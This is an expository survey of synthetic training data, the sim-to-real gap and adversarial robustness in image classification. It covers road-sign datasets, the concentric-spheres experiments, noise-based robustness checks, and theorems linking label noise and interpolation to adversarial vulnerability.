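# Synthetic data and the sim-to-real gap in robustness evaluation

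## What simulated data offers and where it departs from the world

Synthetic data are examples made by a program rather than recorded from the world. The program may be a simulator, which computes each example from explicit rules, as a renderer computes a picture from shapes, materials and light. It may also be a generator, a trained model (such as a text-to-image model or a language model) that produces new examples resembling its training data. Usage differs a little between fields. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) also distinguishes simulated from generated data, while *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) also counts altered copies of real photographs as synthetic.

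Researchers use synthetic data to train machine-learning models and to test their robustness, meaning how well performance holds when an attacker, noise or a change of setting alters the inputs. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a model's performance on synthetic and real data for the same task. Roboticists distinguish this gap from the simulator's own inaccuracy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a system's expected scores in the two. The sim-to-real gap is a performance gap. Every simulator differs from reality, but a model that ignores the features the simulator gets wrong can still score the same in both.

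### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier might read German road signs from a car's camera. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) divides a model's life into training and deployment. During training, a program feeds the model many images, each with its correct class, called the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a measure of error. Before deployment, developers test the model on labelled images that were not used in training. In deployment, the model receives new images without labels. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a well-known collection of real photographs, has 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing, in 43 classes, according to *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020).

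Clean accuracy is the probability that a classifier f correctly labels a random unaltered test image x, meaning that f(x) equals the true label y. It measures performance on images like those in the test set. If the test set has no photos of signs in fog, a clean accuracy of 99% doesn't measure how well the classifier recognizes signs in fog.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) therefore proposed a second measure, corruption robustness, which is a classifier's average accuracy on images with common, unintended degradations. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, it is the probability that f(c(x)) = y when the corruption c is drawn at random. Their benchmark has fifteen types of corruption at five severities each, most with everyday causes. Gaussian noise appears in dim light, motion blur when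 the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals coat a lens. The benchmark is partly synthetic, since an algorithm adds the fog and frost to real photographs.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err rather than drawn at random. An attacker with full access to the model can compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the answer towards a wrong class, then change all the pixels slightly in those directions. The attacker repeats this, pulling the result back whenever it strays too far from the original. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within a given small distance. Because the unaltered input also counts, adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary error rate, and it can be far higher. If one perturbation in a million fools the model on a particular sign, random noise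 will almost never produce it, but an attacker can search for it.

Adversarial training is the defence that comes up most often in the cases. The training program attacks the current model, adds the attacked images to the training set with their correct labels, trains the model further, and then repeats the process. NIST notes that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models, but that the method usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat and takes a lot of computing.

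### Reasons to simulate

The road-sign classifier could learn from renderings instead of photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) provides 105,500 rendered images for this purpose, 500 for each of 211 German sign classes, some of which were published only in 2020 and are still rare on the road. For each image, a program fades the colours of a plain drawing of the sign and overlays a random mask of dirt and old stickers. A generator trained on more than 200 worn signs turns this into a realistic surface. A simulator then mounts the sign on a pole, picks one of 327 recorded surroundings for the background and light, tilts the camera at random, and in three quarters of the images adds a tree that may cast a shadow.

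Once such a pipeline exists, generating another image takes little more than computing time. The pipeline also produces the labels, because the program determines which sign appears and which pixels it covers. Sielemann and colleagues cite an average of 90 minutes for a person to annotate and check a single street photograph pixel by pixel.

For robustness work, the greater attraction of simulated data may be control. A photograph of a sign at dusk is darker than one taken in daylight, but it is probably also noisier and more blurred, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of these changes. A renderer can reproduce the same sign, pole and light while increasing only the motion blur. *MAPS* (2026), a rendered dataset for probing vision models, applies this idea to everyday objects, letting researchers vary background colour, camera position or lighting while the rest stay fixed.

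Simulation allows tests that would be too expensive or dangerous to run for real, such as doctoring a stop sign at a busy junction to see how a moving car responds. *Physical AI* notes that in simulation a grasped object can slip a thousand times from the same starting point, and a fall breaks nothing. Simulation also helps researchers compare methods fairly, because two laboratories can run the same simulator. As *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts it, "it is not possible to 'share the real world.'"

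### Five departures from reality

Missing sensor noise is the simplest departure. Many fast simulators compute an image as if light passed through an ideal pinhole, with no lens flare, colour fringes or distortion from a shutter that reads the picture line by line. When they do add noise, it is often Gaussian with a fixed strength. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real sensor noise varies with temperature, lighting, motion and the surface in view, and that errors at one moment correlate with errors at the next. Sielemann and colleagues simulate the camera in more detail for their road signs. After rendering, their program imitates the blur of a particular 35 mm lens, errors of exposure and white balance, light-dependent noise, motion blur of up to ten pixels, and the traces a camera leaves when it reconstructs colour from its sensor data.

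A simulator can also model the camera perfectly but include too little variety in what it shows. Signs without dirt or wear make the task too easy, and training only on clean signs does not teach a classifier which features remain visible under mud. Variety can also be lost in less obvious ways. The program behind *Synset Signset Germany* uses grey to mark dirt on its templates, so it cannot draw the sign variants that contain grey. It also applies damage regardless of the sign's meaning, which largely removes any real-world link between the type of sign and the dirt it collects.

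Some artefacts reveal an image's class. Suppose an engineer has plenty of photographs of speed limit signs but none of a rare warning sign, so they paste drawings of the warning sign into street scenes. In the resulting training set, only the warning signs have a crisp cut edge. A classifier can reach perfect training accuracy by detecting that edge, which real warning signs lack. Nagano and colleagues explain that training does not prevent this by itself because the label gives an image's class but does not indicate which pixels determine it. They propose penalising the model for sensitivity to pixels outside the object, whose location is available from the synthesis program.

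A simulator can get the physics or appearance of a scene wrong, which is a separate problem from sensor noise in the camera. Real road signs glow at night because they are retroreflective, meaning they send headlight beams back towards the driver. *Synset Signset Germany* leaves this out, and adding camera noise would not restore it. In robotics, these errors usually involve friction, flexible parts and contact between objects. *Physical AI* distinguishes a wrong parameter from a missing mechanism. Measurement can correct a wrong friction coefficient, but it doesn't help if the simulator has no such coefficient.

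The last departure is that labels may not match their examples. Labels are exact when a simulator starts from the label and computes the picture, but a generator may not follow the label it is given. A text-to-image model prompted with "speed limit 50" may draw something closer to 60. Hybrid pipelines have the same weakness. *Physical AI* describes a simulator that renders a cupboard and a generator that then restyles the picture to look more natural. If the generator moves the handle by a few centimetres and the simulator's record of its position isn't updated, the label for where to grasp will be wrong.

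These departures can bias a test in either direction. Spotless signs make a classifier look better than it would on real signs, while an unnaturally harsh imitation of fog could make it look worse than it would on a foggy road.

### Overfitting to a sample and overfitting to a simulator

Ordinary overfitting comes from too few training examples. Among 500 pictures of a stop sign, most might by chance have a tree on the left, and the classifier may learn to rely on the tree. New pictures from the same source reveal the error because the tree is on the right just as often. Adding more training pictures fixes it for the same reason.

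A classifier can also overfit to a simulator by relying on a regularity that holds in every example the simulator can produce. If the simulator never renders retroreflection, for example, generating more images will not add it. Testing on held-out renderings will not reveal the problem either, because they share the regularity and the test score stays high.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, made this precise for two-class classification. Let P be the distribution of real inputs and Q the distribution of synthetic ones, and suppose the correct labelling rule is the same for both. If Q covers everything P can produce, and covers none of it too thinly, guarantees from ordinary learning theory carry over from synthetic to real data. But if some real inputs fall in a region to which Q gives probability zero, a classifier can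 give the best possible answer wherever synthetic data can occur and the opposite answer in the uncovered region. It performs as badly as possible on those real inputs, yet no quantity computed from synthetic data can distinguish it from the best classifier, even with infinitely many samples. This can happen even when the synthetic pictures look nearly right, because the two distributions can be arbitrarily close in average distance without overlapping at all.

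The argument shows that synthetic data cannot rule out the bad classifier, but it does not predict that training will find it. A network's behaviour in the uncovered region depends on its architecture, its random starting point and the training algorithm. The proof also needs a model flexible enough to switch its answer abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Odunlami and colleagues show that limiting how fast the output can change restores a guarantee for real inputs close enough to synthetic ones that the model gets right. Domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings at random during training, enlarges the covered region, but only along the settings the simulator has.

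Choosing the best performer in simulation introduces a separate bias. Suppose an engineer tests many robot controllers in a simulator whose friction and mass settings are slightly off, with errors that average out to zero. The controller with the best score will still tend to be one whose score the errors raised, so the best estimated score is, in expectation, at least as high as the best true score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the excess "simulation optimization bias". Unlike the error from a missing mechanism, this bias shrinks as each score is averaged over more simulator settings, so it is closer to ordinary overfitting.

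*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that too much training in a simulator can distort how perturbations affect vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots using camera images and spoken or written instructions. Simulated results may then be misleading about which perturbations harm performance, as well as how often the robot succeeds.

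### Three separate claims

Discussions of synthetic data tend to run three claims together.

One claim is that training on clean synthetic data makes a classifier brittle, so that it loses more accuracy on imperfect inputs than a comparable classifier trained on real data. To test this fairly, researchers can train the same architecture on rendered and on photographed signs and compare how fast accuracy falls as blur, noise or attacks grow stronger. Lower accuracy on photographs doesn't establish brittleness, because a classifier with a sim-to-real gap might lose ten points in moving from renderings to photographs and then hold steady through heavy blur. Some studies try to separate the gap from brittleness by reporting effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data falls above or below what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

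Wrong labels and noisy measurement may also change conclusions about robustness. Wrong labels in the training set can change the classifier, while wrong labels in the test set change only its score. Suppose 2% of the test labels are wrong and a classifier identifies every sign correctly. It scores 98%, and an evaluator who counts every disagreement with the label as a successful attack will record a 2% attack success rate before any image has been altered.

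The remaining claim is that conclusions about defences carry over from simulation to the world. Such a conclusion may concern the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail), how two defences rank, or merely whether a defence helps. If a defence cuts the success rate from 80% to 20% in simulation and from 40% to 30% on the road, the finding that it helps carries over but the rates do not. Sielemann and colleagues argue that test data must therefore meet a considerably higher standard than training data. Training images need only cover the real task well enough for a classifier to learn it, whereas test images must support a numerical estimate of performance on future photographs. Defences can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to simulation. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attacks but failed against stronger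 ones.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A classifier trained on clean renderings could be brittle, and tests in a simulator with accurate optics could still measure exactly how brittle it is. Mislabelled photographs could reverse the ranking of two defences in a study with no synthetic images. A classifier trained only on real, correctly labelled photographs could pass a simulated test against stickers on signs but fail on the road because the simulated stickers reflected light differently from real ones.

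## Two concentric spheres: noiseless data with a known answer

When a classifier trained on renderings is brittle, the cause could be missing sensor noise, wrong labels or some other mismatch between the simulator and the world. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, ruled out these causes by studying a problem defined entirely by a formula. The same formula generates the training and test points, so there is no real-world data for them to differ from, and anyone can check a point's label by computing its distance from the spheres' center.

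### The dataset and the search for errors

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given by a list of 500 numbers. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Half of the points have length 1 and half have length 1.3 (an arbitrary choice), and their directions are uniformly random. The points therefore lie on two concentric spheres, and the task is to classify each point by its sphere. Every label is correct, and comparing a point's length with any threshold between 1 and 1.3 always gives the right answer.

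Gilmer and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units, on 50 million different points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. At 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about one in seven million, though it may not be zero.

Next they attacked the network with the usual series of small steps, but rescaled the point to its original length after each step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label can't change, and any misclassified point the search finds is one the formula could have produced. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The true mean distance may be smaller, since the search can miss the nearest error.

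Two-dimensional slices through the space show how random testing can miss the network's errors. On a slice in random directions, the network's boundary is close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network classifies the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Such errors are so rare that 20 million random test points included none.

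The results depend heavily on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the network made no errors after training on only 100 points. With between 10 and 90 dimensions, the search eventually stopped finding errors during training. The mean distance levelled off at around 0.7 with 100 dimensions and fell to 0.18 with 500.

### Why a rare error is close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, d the mean distance from a random inner point to the nearest error, and n the number of dimensions. Then d can be at most about

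Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The theorem itself fixes the bound only up to a constant factor, but this formula closely matched distances that Gilmer and colleagues estimated from a million random points.

The first step of the proof is to find the arrangement that puts a fixed amount of error as far as possible from the rest of the sphere. A theorem from 1977 shows that the best arrangement is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere above some height along one axis, like the region around a pole. Scattering the errors would be worse because every point would then have one nearby.

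The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/500, and any single coordinate behaves almost like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies very close to the equator, for any choice of axis. A cap containing 1% of the surface starts only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, which is also roughly its distance from an average point. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.98 and is about 1.27 away from a point on the equator.

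In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows a mean distance of about 0.10, and a rate of one in a million allows about 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. A mean distance of 0.30, the width of the gap between the spheres, requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

To compare real networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever errors were common enough to measure, the measured distances lay close to the optimal curve. These networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust would have required making them more accurate.

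The bound explains why errors are close if a classifier makes any, but not why it makes them, and it places no limit on a classifier with an error rate of exactly zero. It also doesn't fully account for the distance of 0.18. Finding no errors in ten million inner test points suggests an error rate of at most about three in ten million, and at that rate the curve would still allow a distance of 0.22.

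### A network simple enough to inspect

To find out where the errors come from, Gilmer and colleagues turned to a "quadratic network", which has one hidden layer and squares the value of each hidden unit. After a suitable rotation of the input, its output is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on what the network has learned. A negative output means the inner sphere and a positive one the outer. The decision boundary is thus an ellipsoid, and one can read off whether it is perfect. If some α is greater than 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis. If some α is less than 1/1.3², or about 0.59, part of the outer sphere falls inside the ellipsoid. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 values lie between 0.59 and 1.

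With the same unlimited supply of fresh points as before, training reached a perfect solution. With a training set of one million points it did not. The resulting network again made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (Their histogram of the coefficients gives different figures, 394 wrong values and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

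A network can be this accurate with mostly wrong coefficients because a random point's length is spread almost evenly over all 500 axes. The sum is then close to the average coefficient on the inner sphere and 1.69 times that average on the outer one, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker breaks the cancellation by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

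A network can be highly accurate even when it is too small to solve the problem perfectly. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has half the number needed for a perfect solution, but its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer.

In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all coefficients in the permitted range. During training, the average loss on test points kept falling while the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. This happened because the loss depends on the network's confidence in the right answer, averaged over points. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network more confident on typical points while pushing a few coefficients out of range.

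### Classifiers that do better on the spheres

Since a simple rule solves the problem perfectly, other methods might avoid the errors. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, proposed one based on distances between training points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. If a program links all pairs closer than about 1.49, the inner points form one large cluster and the outer points remain isolated. The program can then classify a new point by whether it joins the cluster. (The method is called spectral because it reads off the clusters from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the links.)

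Garg and colleagues proved that this works for all but a tiny share of points, even after an attacker moves them by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375. This is consistent with the bound because the method's error rate shrinks exponentially with dimension, fast enough to offset the √n in the denominator. But 0.0375 is only about a fifth of the distance at which the search found the original network's errors, although the guarantee also covers moves that leave the sphere. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't establish how well the method does in 500 dimensions.

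Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether a classifier's confidence could at least show when its predictions are uncertain. They used a model with ellipsoidal boundaries, much like the quadratic network, and only 1,000 training points. The single best-fitting model had an error rate below one in 100,000, but an attack found a point where it gave the wrong class a probability of 0.999. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many models that fit the data. With 1,000 sampled models, the highest wrong-class probability the attack could find was 0.558, and average confidence in the right answer on ordinary points fell only slightly, to 97.6%. Averaging models fitted to random resamples of the training data, a common substitute that needs less computation, reduced the highest wrong-class probability only to 0.961.

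The best result came from building in the assumption that all 500 weights are similar, which is true because the spheres look the same in every direction. This brought the worst case down to 0.341 and restored almost complete confidence on ordinary points. Bekasov and Murray acknowledge that they made this assumption because of what they knew about the problem. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the similar theoretical point that a network whose output can't change under rotation has no adversarial examples on the spheres. An idealised Bayesian network without that property has none either, but it has to return "don't know" for many ordinary points.

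Concentric spheres can also mislead researchers about networks in general. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) studied a related failure, in which a network misclassifies every training point when the point is rescaled onto the other sphere. They traced this to the network's reliance on a point's direction, when only its distance from the center matters here. Making one constant in the output layer large enough removed the failure. They doubt that the effect matters for more realistic data, where direction carries information.

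### Whether images have the same geometry

The bound depends on the sphere being equally wide in all directions, and images are not like that. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that vary mostly along about 100 directions. They constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction of greatest variation. Its mean distance from a digit was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits leaves a lot of room for improvement. Adversarial training had already raised the distance to about 5.0 with an error rate of 1.4%, which shows that robustness on MNIST can rise without any gain in accuracy.

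Later measurements on other datasets are consistent with this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for estimating from samples how much of a dataset must lie near an error set of a given size, and concluded that geometry is not the sole reason for adversarial vulnerability. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the estimates in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed an attacker to change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The earlier method had found an error set that covered about 5% of the images and put 18.1% within the attacker's reach. Prescott and colleagues found one that put only 6.3% within reach. Anyone who knows the correct labels can define a classifier that errs only on that set, but training may not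 be able to produce it.

Still, dimension does seem to matter for images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and trained a separate network on each. They estimated that the images of a class occupy an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rises. Theorems about inevitable adversarial examples assume the opposite, and one of them gave a meaningless negative probability with their estimates. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small volume, a condition these images satisfy. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution. For one classifier, the squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of images was about ten times smaller at 400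 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause this.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks. They estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions, while the inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Most of these inputs look like noise to a person. Because the region for "cat" spans nearly all of the dimensions, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as this account predicts.

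Results on other synthetic data with a known answer also suggest that the learning method matters. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the best possible classifier. They report that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, consistently learned to be robust on these data, and that the trend held on real images. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a trained classifier brittle.

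### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the geometry of spheres to real photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They didn't need to know how photographs are distributed, because they studied random noise around a single photograph. Suppose a program adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of a photograph's n numbers. Almost all of the noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√n from the photograph, in a thin spherical shell around it. If a classifier gets a fraction μ < 1/2 of the copies wrong, at least half of all the copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. As with the concentric spheres, this holds for any classifier.

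But an attacker usually starts from the clean photograph, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error depends on the shape of the decision boundary, and if the boundary is flat, it is again σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with σ = 0.1 a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. If 1% of these copies fool a classifier with a flat boundary, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original.

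Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the prediction holds for them. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate around each test image and the distance to the nearest error an attack found. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. The perturbations that fool these networks were therefore about as small as one would expect from the networks' error rates in random noise.

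The connection gives a simple check on proposed defences, since counting errors in noise is much easier than finding the strongest attack. Ford and colleagues tried it on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Adversarial training, which does work, improved it. But a defence can also pass the check for the wrong reasons, or fail it and still be useful. For example, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. The connection also doesn't extend to every common corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

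These results only partly test the claim that clean synthetic data make classifiers brittle. Classifiers trained on the spheres were brittle despite noiseless inputs and perfect labels, so the cause wasn't mislabelled training examples, which can be a separate source of vulnerability. Nor was it a gap to reality, because the errors lie on the same spheres as the training data. But Gilmer and colleagues didn't train on a noisy version of the spheres, and the quadratic network became perfect when trained on more of the same clean data. Ford and colleagues came closer to testing whether cleanness itself does harm. They found that adding random noise to training photographs moderately improved robustness to attacks, although a CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images and only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

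## Wrong labels in the training set and adversarial vulnerability

Unlike the concentric spheres, most real training sets contain some wrong labels, which can cause additional errors. Large networks often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones. This often does little harm to their accuracy on new images, a phenomenon statisticians call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

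Suppose a photograph of a 30 km/h sign has the label "50" in the training set. A network that memorises this label classifies that photograph as "50", and probably slightly altered copies of it too. These copies occupy a small region of the input space. Other photographs of 30 signs almost never fall in this region, so test accuracy barely changes. But if a correctly classified photograph lies just outside the region, an attacker can move it inside with a small perturbation.

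In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) argue that classifiers that interpolate noisy labels can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even as their accuracy approaches the best possible. With any amount of label noise, mislabelled points come arbitrarily close to every input as the training set grows, so every neighbourhood contains errors even as their total share shrinks to zero. This result applies in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't estimate how much damage a few thousand wrong labels do to an actual network.

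### Adding wrong labels to MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, measured that damage by changing labels at random. For their simplest dataset, they made 4,000 training images by copying one of two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1, and adding independent normal noise to each pixel. They flipped some of the labels, trained a small network, and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel, about a quarter of the range.

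The outcome depended on the variance of the pixel noise. At 0.1, the copies of a digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. At 0.5, the copies differed enough for the network to fit every label. Its test error rose, and its error under attack rose more. At 0.3, the network did not memorise the wrong labels when there were few of them, and it made no test errors with or without an attack. Once there were enough wrong labels for it to start memorising them, its error under attack climbed rapidly while its ordinary test error stayed very low.

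Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representations of the images. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the argument predicts. For example, an attacked 0 that the network classified as a 1 tended to lie near a training 0 labelled "1". The network also learned the correct labels first. After 20 iterations it had a fairly good decision boundary, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160, when it had fitted the wrong labels too. This may be why stopping training early helps against attacks. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found the same order in a simplified model, where the network first learned the signal shared by a class and memorisation of the mislabelled examples gradually took over. In a matching run without flipped labels, the shared signal dominated.

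On the full datasets, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a chosen share of the training images. They used one network for MNIST and three standard architectures for CIFAR-10. As the share of random labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply and ordinary test error rose much more slowly. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, DenseNet121, an attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.004 produced 80% error when 10% of the labels were random. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. With 70% random labels, a limit of 0.001 was enough to produce 80% error. Some of the errors at 70% noise would probably occur without an attack, since ordinary accuracy also suffers when most labels are random.

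Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels. But randomly labelling 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images would produce about 8,100 wrong labels, since one random label in ten is right by chance, so by this estimate the network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

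Adversarial training also tends to leave unusual but correctly labelled images unfitted, because a strange-looking dog is hard to distinguish from a mislabelled cat when the training set contains only one of each. This lowers accuracy on similar test images. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, training against progressively stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77% and then to 81.62%.

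MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain wrong labels even when researchers add none. Sanyal and colleagues found several, but concluded that removing them would not be enough to make a network robust.

### A guarantee for any distribution

In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved that enough wrong labels make every interpolating classifier vulnerable, whatever the distribution of the data. Suppose a training set has two classes and m inputs drawn independently from a distribution μ, and each label has probability η of being flipped. An attacker can move an input up to a distance ρ. Let C be any closed and bounded region of the input space, and let μ(C) be the share of inputs that fall in it.

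The covering number N of the region is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. The shape of a ball depends on the distance measure. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to ρ, the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel, and each ball is a cube with sides of length ρ. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so the attacker can move an input from one to the other.

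The theorem states that if

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · ln(2N / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. This holds for any type of classifier and any training method. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues required the data to lie in dense balls that each contain only one class, which real images may not satisfy.

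To prove the theorem, Paleka and Sanyal first pick the class that makes up at least half of the inputs in the region. They cover the region with N balls and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class. Since there are only N balls, the discarded ones together hold less than half of the class, so the remaining balls hold at least half.

Each training example of this class in the region has a chance of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a flipped label. When m is as large as the theorem requires, every remaining ball almost certainly receives at least one such example. An interpolating classifier misclassifies that example, and an attacker can reach it from anywhere in the ball. All inputs of this class in the remaining balls are therefore vulnerable, and their total probability is at least μ(C)/4.

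Suppose, for example, that 20% of inputs fall in a small cube with sides of length ρ and the rest spread thinly over a much larger cube. A single ball covers the small cube, so N = 1 and μ(C) = 0.2. In any number of dimensions, with a noise rate of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires 8/(0.2 × 0.05) × ln 200 examples, or about 4,240, and guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 0.05.

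The 4,240 examples are more than necessary. About 850 of them fall in the small cube, and about 42 of those have wrong labels. But a single wrong label in the cube's more common class makes all of that class's inputs in the cube vulnerable, and about 920 examples give a 99% chance of at least one such label.

### Why the guarantee doesn't explain the experiments

For MNIST, the theorem requires an impossible number of examples. An image has 784 pixels, and with ρ = 0.2, five small cubes span the range of each pixel, so covering every possible image takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate 10⁷⁸⁴. The experiments, however, showed a strong effect with about 50,000 images.

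Actual digits fill only a tiny part of this space, which lowers the covering number. If a dataset's images varied in only k dimensions, N would grow roughly as (1/ρ)ᵏ. Paleka and Sanyal estimated k from the trade-off between noise and perturbation size in the DenseNet121 figures. Reducing the noise from 70% to 10% left one-seventh as many random labels, and a perturbation four times larger compensated, so 4ᵏ ≈ 7 and k ≈ 1.4. CIFAR-10 images vary in far more dimensions (Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for a single class), so the theorem can't explain the size of the effect.

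Paleka and Sanyal showed with a counterexample that a cleverer proof would not help without further assumptions. In their example, the inputs are uniformly random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the correct class depends on whether the first coordinate is greater than 1/2. The classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. As on the concentric spheres, random points are almost always far apart and close to the equator, so hardly any new input lies within 1/4 of a mislabelled training point or near the boundary between the classes.

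This classifier's adversarial risk tends to zero as the dimension d grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training examples and any noise rate below 100%. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. A guarantee that covers all distributions and all interpolating classifiers therefore requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

### Inductive bias

The classifier in the counterexample confines each error to a single point, which a trained network is unlikely to do. Many classifiers fit the same training data, and a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of them rather than others.

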